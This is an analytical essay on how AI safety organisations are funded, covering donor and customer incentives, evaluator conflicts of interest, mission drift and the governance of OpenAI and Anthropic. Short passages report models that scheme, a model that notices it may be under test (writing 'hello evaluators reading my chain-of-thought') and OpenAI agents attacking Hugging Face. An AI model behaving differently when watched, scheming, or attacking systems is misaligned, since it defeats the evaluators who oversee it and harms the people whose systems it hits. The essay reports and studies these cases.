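Founders who publish such accounts are an unusual group. Many organisations close without explaining why, and those that survive have less reason to write about their mistakes. Founders can also see delays more easily than a funder's private doubts, so they may blame slow grantmaking when the funder had really decided to refuse them.

Apart Research, which runs research events and trains newcomers, had similar problems to the organisations that closed, but it survived. In 2025 it appealed for $954,800 to keep eight staff for a year and warned that it might have to disband the team. It blamed slow replies and a refusal from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was short of money. It admitted that, much like CAIP, it had grown on the assumption that its funding would keep rising. Apart later described itself as working at full capacity. It already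 had money from many sources, which may have protected it as a second grant protected the NIH laboratories.

The table gives a rough judgement of what a firm answer within two months would have changed for the four that failed.

| Organisation | Most likely causes | Effect of an answer within two months |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinal | Refusals, an unfinished product, competition from AI companies | Less time on savings, and perhaps no switch to a company |
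| Arkose | Refusals | More time to redesign the programme, if the answer came with reasons |
| CAIP | Refusals after rapid hiring | A warning, perhaps before its last hires |
| AISafety.com | A lost customer and unhelpful data | Almost none |

Faster funding alone would probably not have saved any of them. Larger funders' budgets might have helped more. Arkose fell just short of funders' standards in 2025, and a funder that nearly triples its spending may accept projects it would once have narrowly refused. Arkose's $200,000 would also barely qualify as a pre-seed grant under Project Tailwind. Coordinal's $1 million request was well within Tailwind's range, but a larger budget would not have given Mehta the research experience that Coefficient Giving wanted.

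A newer application site could at least have saved Coordinal's founders some work. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a site where an organisation keeps one profile for many funders instead of answering the same questions for each. The site's first funding round, with Manifund, was to give out $1 million, enough for five grants of the size Arkose needed.

CAIP is the strongest evidence that quick grants alone won't solve the problem. Its 2024 donors decided in half an hour, and their speed encouraged Green-Lowe to build a team that cost $1.6 million a year, even though they hadn't promised to renew their grants. A slower funder that committed the same money for two years would have served him better.

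## Which safety work donors and customers will pay for

Which safety work gets funded depends partly on whether the money comes from customers or donors. Customers pay for protection they can use themselves, so no business would have paid CAIP to lobby for mandatory safety audits. Donors, by contrast, pay for work they believe in.

| Work | Who benefits most | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools for AI agents | Businesses that use agents, and the public if the tools also catch dangerous behaviour | Those businesses |
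| Security testing | Businesses that attackers could break into | Those businesses and AI developers |
| Evaluations of advanced models | The public, governments and developers | A handful of developers, governments, donors |
| Basic alignment research | Everyone, including rival developers | Donors and governments |
| Policy research | Governments and the public | Donors and some governments |
| Public advocacy | The public | Donors |

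Customers have little reason to pay for protection from a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company's AI agents have a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a monitoring tool would remove that risk. To society as a whole, the tool is worth up to:

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $1 million a year

A company with $1 billion of assets cannot lose more than $1 billion, so the same protection is worth only $1,000 a year to its owners. They will probably buy the tool only if it also prevents ordinary failures, such as a deleted database or a leak of customers' data. Laws or insurers could narrow the gap by requiring more protection.

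### Hobbhahn's argument for AGI safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues that some tools can make a profit by addressing ordinary failures and also reduce extreme risks. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means AI that can competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more.

He assumes that AGI will be a scaled-up version of today's systems, so tools for testing and monitoring current models will still be useful later. Even if an agent's reasoning becomes unreadable, for example, he expects its exchanges with other software to stay in code and English for longer, where a monitor can read them. He says his whole case depends on this assumption. Anyone who thinks safety mainly needs a theoretical breakthrough has reason to reject it.

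Some evidence supports the premise. Since late 2024, researchers have seen what Hobbhahn calls "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, including models that scheme. But tests can lose their value as models improve. Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved less than its predecessors but commented more often that it might be in a test. In one case it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo was therefore less confident that the model's behaviour had really improved.

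Hobbhahn's next premise is that some problems that many customers would pay to solve overlap with the problems behind extreme risk. Access controls that stop a malicious employee would also limit a misaligned AI. A good method for seeing inside a model could help a business understand the model's everyday mistakes and help a safety researcher look for deception. A company that works on common failures also gets far more data than one that waits for rare ones. Hobbhahn accepts that the two sets of problems differ in many ways.

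He expects the market to grow because people will need tools to oversee AI as it takes over more of the economy. He estimates that IT security is about 5–10% the size of the IT market. If AI safety reached the same share of a $1 trillion AI market, it would be worth $50–100 billion a year. Eric Ho, an entrepreneur who later co-founded the interpretability company Goodfire, made a similar guess in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* in 2023.

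Both men reason by analogy with security, so their agreement adds little evidence. Businesses buy security because attackers hurt them directly and often. This makes the analogy a reasonable guide to spending to prevent leaks and faulty agents, but a poor one for catastrophes. Hobbhahn notes that the market could be much smaller if alignment turns out to be easy.

Hobbhahn also thinks safety research will need a lot of money as AI takes over more of the work. He expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would supply such sums faster than donors would. Resolution's large, quickly approved grant has since weakened the case for that guess.

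Hobbhahn argues that even if safety products are profitable, purely commercial companies would probably build them too late, because somebody has to create the market before it is obvious. They would also lack people who understand extreme risks well enough to prepare for a failure nobody has seen yet. His argument is plausible for scheming, which few businesses worry about, but less so for AI security, where commercial firms already compete.

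He doesn't think the argument covers all safety work. He thinks market feedback would harm most theoretical research and most work on AI governance, so either nonprofits should do that work or a small team should do it inside a larger organisation that shields it from the need for profit. Some useful research could support a small consultancy but would never grow enough to interest investors.

Hobbhahn would like funders to pay for six months of exploration before founders choose a legal form. The money would become shares if the founders found a product and a donation if they didn't. This would suit a team like Coordinal, though investors would have to accept that some of their money might become a donation.

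### Investors and customers prefer security

Hobbhahn called monitoring the most obvious AGI safety product but said nobody had yet verified this in practice. Apollo Research is now trying to verify it with Watcher, its monitoring tool for coding agents. Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that Watcher is used on trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a month. If a busy coding agent gets through 10 million tokens a day, one trillion a month corresponds to about 3,300 agents.

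Watcher's customers are multinational businesses and companies that build agents. Some businesses clearly want monitoring, but the volume of text does not show how much they pay or whether the tool has caught anything relevant to a catastrophe. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* calls the product an "AI security tool", a category that corporate buyers already understand.

Investors favour the same category, as Mehta found when raising money for Coordinal. Of the five early rounds in 2026 described earlier, three funded cybersecurity or proofs that software is correct, and only Apollo's funded work on models that pursue their own goals. Acquirers have shown the same preference. In 2025, two cybersecurity companies bought startups that defend AI software against attack: Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera.

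This preference is consistent with Hobbhahn's argument, because he expects security and extreme risk to overlap, but it makes it harder for a company to keep to work that addresses both. He gives the example of a startup that sells safety evaluations to AI developers, who then ask for tests of how capable their models are and for simulated tasks on which to train them. Both sell for more than safety evaluations and help developers build stronger AI.

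One reader who was considering building monitors suggested asking whether the capabilities team of an AI company that cared only about money could have built the same product. If so, the product may mainly make AI more reliable and therefore more profitable. Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors would make commercial AI more useful, but thought they were very unlikely to advance the most capable models, since AI companies already employ hundreds of people to do that full-time. The reader answered that a more profitable AI industry would also attract more investment, and that those employees are not all working on monitors.

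Another commenter saw the extra profit as an advantage. People often describe safety as a tax on AI because it adds cost. If some safety work makes AI more valuable, companies will do it without outside pressure. That makes the work more likely to get done, but it also weakens the case for devoting scarce altruistic effort to it.

A third commenter thought founders should first build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. Many successful startups change direction at least once. But the plan depends on whether investors and staff who joined for the first product will agree to build the second, which Hobbhahn doubted in his earlier warning to founders.

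### What AI developers build themselves

AI developers can also compete with safety startups. They know their models best, can change them directly and can include a safety feature in a product that customers already have. In 2023, Ho considered OpenAI a substantial threat to a startup that would put strict limits on what AI agents could do. He also expected nonprofits that test models for free to compete with evaluation companies, and established software firms to compete with monitoring companies.

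Much of this has happened. Claude Code made part of Coordinal's work redundant. OpenAI has its own systems for catching misaligned behaviour, and Apollo has written about testing one of them, auto-review, which is part of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, develops Docent, a tool for studying how agents behave. Hobbhahn thinks a company could have built it.

Goodfire is the best evidence that a startup can still make something developers want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. In 2023, Ho had written that it was still quite early for interpretability software. If the report is right, OpenAI considered buying this expertise instead of building it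 up alone, despite having enormous resources.

If Goodfire had accepted, its investors would have made a lot of money, but the field would have lost an independent supplier, and OpenAI's rivals might have lost access to Goodfire's tools. So a sale could prove that the product was useful while reducing the number of people who benefit from it.

Startups have an advantage over a developer's own team when customers use models from several companies, because one tool can cover all the models. They are also better placed to judge a developer's claims, because few people will trust a company's assessment of itself. OpenAI has outsiders run independent evaluations and review its methods, and has outside specialists try the model in their own fields. The market for this work is small, though. Ho noted that each developer could be a valuable customer for a testing company, but there are very few developers.

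### How donors select work

Donors can fund work that no customer will buy, but they also have preferences. The main private funders were on course to give AI safety roughly $1.4 billion in 2026, though about a quarter of that is a projection for Longview. Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70% of the total, so a founder it rejects may have nowhere else to ask for several million dollars.

Coefficient Giving appears to give research credentials a lot of weight. It quickly funded a Fields medallist but turned down Mehta for having too little research experience. Credentials are a sensible guide when a grantmaker cannot judge the research directly, but they are a weaker guide to whether somebody can run an organisation or build software. The preference also favours people who have already trained at a university or AI company.

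Large donors also influence what founders propose. In a call for proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy warned that tests of AI capabilities were not on track to play the role people expected of them. It listed three areas, with examples and requirements for each, and expected most strong proposals to focus on one. Its earlier call, in November 2023, funded several benchmarks that testers later used on models before release. Companies had little reason to pay for public benchmarks that their rivals could use, so the calls filled a gap. But if a funder this large misjudges what matters, many organisations will make the same mistake.

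Advocacy suits donors less well. CAIP's director, Green-Lowe, could not find out exactly why institutional funders had refused to fund it, but at least one major donor described trying to estimate the difference CAIP had made. The donor asked how much good CAIP's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing.

Whether CAIP's work was worth its budget depends on tiny differences in how much it raised the chance of a law passing. Suppose a strict safety law would prevent $10 billion of harm. If CAIP raised the chance of passing it by 0.1 percentage points a year, its work was worth $10 million a year, about six times its budget. If it raised the chance by 0.01 points, its work was worth $1 million a year, less than it spent. Nobody can measure such small changes. A donor who looks at how close a bill came to passing will tend to prefer modest bills, even if an ambitious one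 would be worth more on average.

Donors may have had good reasons to refuse CAIP in particular, as some commenters believed. But advocacy depends unusually heavily on donors' preferences because it has no customers, whereas a monitoring company that offends a grantmaker can still sell its product.

### Payment for testing AI models

Organisations that test AI models have to decide whether to accept money from the developers. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it has used a large amount of free access to their models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. When it publishes an assessment of a company, it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot avoid.

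Apollo Research normally asks to be paid for its evaluations. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should become an established industry whose members earn a fair market price. The fee must not depend on what Apollo finds. Apollo also refuses other grants or investment from any organisation it tests or expects to test, and it takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being tested.

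OpenAI described a similar rule in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It said it sometimes paid private consultants for testing, but that payment never depended on what they found.

Such a rule protects the current fee but not the next one. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year from a developer and a harsh report would cut the chance of another contract from 90% to 50%. The report then costs the evaluator an average of:

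(0.9 − 0.5) × $500,000 = $200,000

An evaluator that works for free can still lose future access if it displeases a developer, so METR avoids only part of the problem. METR (2025) disclosed in *2025 gpt-oss methodology review* that OpenAI had reviewed the text before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions but removed a reference to an earlier draft of an OpenAI paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

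Government funding does not guarantee testers access to developers' models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. OpenAI also contributes to the institute's Alignment Project, so even a government tester can have a financial tie to a company it examines. A law requiring developers to give qualified testers access would help more than any funding policy, because developers could no longer keep out their critics.

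### The evaluators inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo agreed to send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is investigating whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether models have tried to do so in tests or inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect such attempts from the models' reasoning. Apollo had tested GPT-6 Astra for only three days before its release, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them.

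OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

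Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week assessment pilot with OpenAI, though the company pays for the computing and provides equipment and workspace. Under the other terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

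These terms affect the result more than the fee does. An unpaid evaluator that cannot publish its findings about an internal model may tell the public less than a paid one that can. If evaluators have the right to describe the restrictions on their work, readers can judge how much weight to give a report that finds no problems, though they still can't see the missing evidence.

Critics thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team also had to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to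 deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo Research shared some of the doubts. Before the pilot, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the terms did not meet Apollo's standards. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training".

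Apollo's public complaint is some evidence that it can still criticise a company it works with closely. But it accepted a pilot that fell below its own standards, and its website displays praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. Such endorsements are valuable to a company with a product to sell, and a policy on fees does not cover them.

Goodfire's researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

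### The FrontierMath dispute

Secrecy about funding can do more damage than the funding itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which its contract had prevented it from saying earlier.

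OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems to check the results. But outsiders couldn't verify the agreement, and some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted it should have pushed harder for the right to tell them.

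Critics had a good complaint even without proof that OpenAI had cheated. When OpenAI announced an impressive score, readers judged it without knowing that the company had paid for the test and seen many of the answers. Disclosure from the start would have let readers discount the result and let the mathematicians decide with that knowledge whether to take part.

In *Support Us*, Epoch AI now lists its paid work, which includes model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small pilot for a new benchmark with Anthropic in 2024, and work for METR and the British government. The list lets readers see conflicts of interest, but Epoch still has an incentive to build the kind of test a client would like.

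| Organisation | Money from AI developers | Main safeguards | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free use of models | Refuses donations from staff of leading AI companies; discloses remaining conflicts | Developers control access |
| Apollo Research | Normally a market fee | Fee does not depend on findings; no other grants or investment from companies it tests | Hope of further contracts |
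| Transluce, in the OpenAI pilot | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Publishes refused requests; full report goes to a board committee | No public results on internal-only models |
| Epoch AI | Fees for some projects | Publishes a list of paid work | Clients may influence what it measures |

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

An organisation can refuse money from AI companies and still depend on people who got rich from those companies. This dependence could become a much larger problem now that Anthropic is a public company and its staff can sell shares. Some of the money from those sales will probably go to groups whose job is to monitor Anthropic.

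Donors can affect what safety groups do without giving any improper instructions. If donors who like Anthropic's approach prefer groups that work with the company, those groups will grow faster than groups that want to stop it from building stronger AI. Medicine has a similar problem when a drug company funds the institute that evaluates its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but the funding makes it harder for the institute to publish unfavourable results.

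But Anthropic's employees do not all think alike, and some may fund its critics. Governments and older foundations also support safety work. The danger therefore depends partly on how large a share of the money comes from AI companies' staff and founders. If other private funding stays at $1.4 billion a year, staff and founders would have to give about $950 million a year to supply 40% of the total. They could quite possibly give that much, since over five years it would come to just over 6% of the $75 billion that Anthropic's pledged shares were worth when it went public.

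METR has tightened its rules on donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. Under this wording, a pooled fund could still pass on employees' money if its managers, rather than the employees, chose METR.

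The ban also doesn't cover everyone who profits from AI. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn's broad policy has been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Before investing in Anthropic, he worried that doing so would look like approval of the company, but he did not think the world would clearly have been better if he had refused.

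Apollo's conflict-of-interest rule has a similar gap. Apollo takes no investment from the developers it tests, but one of its investors, Macroscopic, has also invested in Anthropic. The rule would remove an employee with Anthropic shares from a test of Claude, but it would not necessarily stop an investor with the same shares from having a say in Apollo.

Coefficient Giving has had to manage such conflicts for years. Moskovitz, its main donor, invested in the same Anthropic round as Tallinn. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to lead its work on AI, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and regularly disclosed this at the start of meetings. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy covered cases in which private gain, including to family members, could influence a decision or appear to. Such a policy can remove a grantmaker from a grant, but it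 is much harder to apply to the donor who funds all the grants.

Strict rules about whose money to accept also reduce an organisation's income. Barnes wrote that a shortage of donations limited METR's hiring to some degree, especially as AI companies kept raising salaries. METR can turn down donations from AI company employees partly because it has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. A new evaluator with six months of money left may find it much harder to follow the same rule.

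## Mission drift and whether legal structure prevents it

METR's and Apollo's rules about whose money to accept help keep their reports honest. The rules do less to prevent mission drift, which is a gradual and lasting shift away from an organisation's stated purpose and towards what its funding rewards.

Organisations also change course for good reasons. Elverlin closed AISafety.com's automation business partly because tests with GPT-4 had undermined his research idea. Dropping the research but keeping the business for its one paying customer would have been mission drift.

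Outsiders can struggle to tell mission drift from a reasoned change, because people who drift usually have a reason to offer. A reasoned change tends to follow new evidence that the organisation can publish, and it sometimes costs the organisation money. Drift is more likely if the leaders abandon a promise just as it becomes expensive, or explain the change only after signing a deal. A single decision rarely settles the question, but several in a row that all suit the same investor are much stronger evidence of drift.

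### Lenders and hospitals that became companies

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people, and many began as nonprofits. Critics feared that commercial lenders would move to richer customers, since one large loan costs less to administer than fifty small ones. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm tested this with 11 years of data on 379 lenders in 74 countries. They found that the average loan had not grown across the industry. Lenders whose average profits rose did tend to make larger loans, but so did those whose costs rose, so inefficiency can also lead a lender to serve fewer poor customers.

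Loan size does not measure what borrowers pay. Compartamos, a Mexican lender, began as a nonprofit and became a company in 2000. By 2006 it had grown from about 60,000 borrowers to more than 600,000, and its loans were still small. But borrowers were paying roughly 100% a year in interest and tax, and in 2007 the owners sold 30% of the company for about $450 million. People could defend the company for reaching ten times as many poor customers or criticise it for how much it charged them.

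Hospitals offer a cleaner comparison. Karen Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among Medicare patients and the share of poor patients did not diverge between the two groups. Gabriel Picone and colleagues (2002) had earlier found that staffing fell, profits rose and more patients died in the first year or two after a conversion, though most of the decline in quality later faded.

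Conversion therefore does not always damage a mission, at least where outsiders can count deaths and a government insurer pays many of the bills. An AI safety organisation has no measure comparable to a death rate, so it could lower its standards for longer before anyone noticed.

### OpenAI from charity to company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the public's benefit. Supporters pledged $1 billion, but by 2019 OpenAI had raised only $130 million, according to the nonprofit lawyer interviewed in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*.

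In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money and reward staff with a share of its profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and most directors could not hold a stake in it. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The company warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

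The 2019 change looks like a reasoned decision. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui, thought OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations, and she agreed. OpenAI explained the change publicly and put the limits in place before it took billions from Microsoft.

Those limits proved weaker than they looked. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered him a job, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors considered writing off their stakes. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Chan Loui points out that employees had a financial interest in the company, while few people were left to defend the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors were part-time, and it reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, whereas investors valued the company at $157 billion in 2024.

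In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control and leave the nonprofit with a minority of the shares. A group of former employees, researchers and lawyers fought the plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign against the plan, calls the final version much better than the proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

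OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. Its for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Ordinary shares replaced those with capped returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* treats the end of the caps as a key part of the deal.

A simplified example shows what the foundation gave up. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the caps, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps but only $1.3 trillion from its stake. The two arrangements pay the same when the total, T, satisfies:

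T − $1 trillion = 0.26T, so T ≈ $1.35 trillion

The foundation is better off than it was under the profit caps unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

The 2025 change looks more like drift than the 2019 one because investors asked for it. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Gad Weiss, 2026) cites a report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI removing the cap within two years. OpenAI could answer that it needs investors' money to pursue its mission, which is probably true, but the same argument would justify almost any concession.

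*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay that mostly favours companies, lists two other common complaints about OpenAI: by 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and about half of its safety researchers left that year. The departures are more worrying, though researchers also leave for better offers.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can still do

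According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions or stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. But the foundation no longer has the right to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds.

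Shareholders can also remove directors, with a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its original 26% against a removal, the proportion of other shareholders who must agree is:

66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

Microsoft held about 27% when the restructuring closed, so it could also have blocked such a vote. Shareholders are therefore unlikely to remove the board over the foundation's objections.

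Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, and only the price at the end counts, so the warrant gives little reason to rush out any particular model. Holding a large stake in a fast-growing company probably gives the foundation a stronger reason to prefer speed.

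The foundation has used some of its powers. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but saw no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. The public does not know whether the committee heard about this at the time.

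The OpenAI Foundation's independence is also doubtful because nearly all its directors sit on the company's board, so to remove that board they would have to dismiss themselves. In 2026 the foundation appointed two more shared directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement with the states requires a second director besides Kolter who serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was once on Ought's board, appears to fill that seat. The foundation has put him on the safety committee, and he can observe the company's board but not vote.

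### Who can take OpenAI to court

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the substance of his complaint. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal. Musk had only three years to sue, so donors who wait to see how a restructuring turns out risk losing the chance to sue.

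State attorneys general have more power, since they supervise charities on the public's behalf. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued both the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws in its heading, and those laws also apply to ordinary businesses. The state could probably have brought much the same case even if OpenAI had never been a charity.

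### Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they worried about how OpenAI was balancing safety and profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and in 2023 it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds special shares that let it elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. It can also block certain major changes to the company.

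Anthropic planned for its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, though Anthropic picked the first group. They must weigh shareholders' interests as well as the mission. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic's announcement did not give the required percentage, so outsiders could not tell from it how easily investors might override the trustees.

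Critics saw mission drift when Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The revised policy no longer committed it to pausing unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

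Supporters can call this a reasoned change, because Anthropic published its argument and a pause by one company might achieve little. Critics can reply that competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is expensive. The change fits both readings. A better test would be whether Anthropic delays a profitable model under the new policy when its own reports give it reason to.

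A reply under *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* points out that Anthropic refused to remove safeguards for the US military with a $200 million contract at stake. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic does not base every decision on revenue, but it concerns how customers use its models rather than how fast Anthropic builds them.

### Why two giants prove little about a small organisation

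Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies are too few to separate the effect of their structures from everything else about them. They are also very unusual companies.

| Anthropic's round | Amount raised | Median round of that type at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | $11 million |
| Series B, 2022 | $580 million | $23 million |
| Series C, 2023 | $450 million | $25 million |

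Investors this eager will accept terms they might refuse an unknown founder. OpenAI's need for money was just as unusual. By 2024 Microsoft had reportedly committed over $13 billion to it, about 8,000 times the yearly running costs of the ten-person Center for AI Policy. Hardly anyone else could have provided that much, whereas many donors could afford to replace a small organisation's largest funder.

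Connor Leahy and his co-founders started Conjecture in London in 2022 as a for-profit alignment company. It raised roughly $10 million, mostly from investors. It first worked on interpretability and other research ideas, then switched to building AI that reasons in steps people can follow. It also released Verbalize, a transcription tool. In 2023, anonymous critics complained on the EA Forum that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety.

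Conjecture's change of research looks reasoned, since the company published its doubts about its earlier work and its case for the new approach. Verbalize, its transcription tool, is harder to judge because it does little for safety itself but could fund safety research. It would be evidence of drift if the product had come to occupy the company's staff, as Hobbhahn feared might happen at safety startups. Leahy continued to campaign for strict limits on AI development, which was unlikely to please technology investors.

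Nonprofits face similar accusations. In 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and wants to automate the whole economy. Critics complained that donors who cared about safety had paid for expertise that would now speed up AI. Epoch had no shareholders pushing it in that direction, but its charitable status could not stop its staff from leaving.

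It is doubtful that Epoch itself drifted, because its stated purpose is to study where AI is heading and it never adopted the aim of slowing AI down. The episode still shows that donors should check an organisation's stated purpose instead of assuming that it shares theirs. Coefficient Giving evidently remained satisfied, since it later gave Epoch $68 million.

### Who can enforce each protection

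| Protection | Who can enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| PBC directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit | Shareholders who together own at least 2% of a private company | Courts leave the balance largely to directors |
| Independent or mission directors | The directors themselves, by voting or resigning | The rest of the board outvotes them |
| A trust that elects directors | The trustees | Shareholders change its powers, or trustees defer to managers |
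| Founders' shares with extra votes | The founders | The founders change their minds |
| A cap on profits | Whoever would receive the excess | That party agrees to give it up |
| Control by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, with the state attorney general watching | The same people run both organisations |

The PBC duty comes from section 365 of Delaware's company law. Not For Private Gain calls it "toothless in practice", and Weiss knows of no reported case in which shareholders sued to enforce it. A controlling shareholder who thinks the directors are neglecting the public benefit can replace them, but cannot normally tell them what to decide. Since 2020, shareholders with a simple majority of the votes have been able to drop PBC status with the board's approval, unless the charter requires a larger majority. Founders who want the status to last should therefore write that requirement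 into the charter.

Apollo's mission directors and Luthien's seven-vote shares both go beyond the duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC), but only Apollo's mission directors offer some protection if the founders themselves drift from the mission.

### Money and computing as informal power

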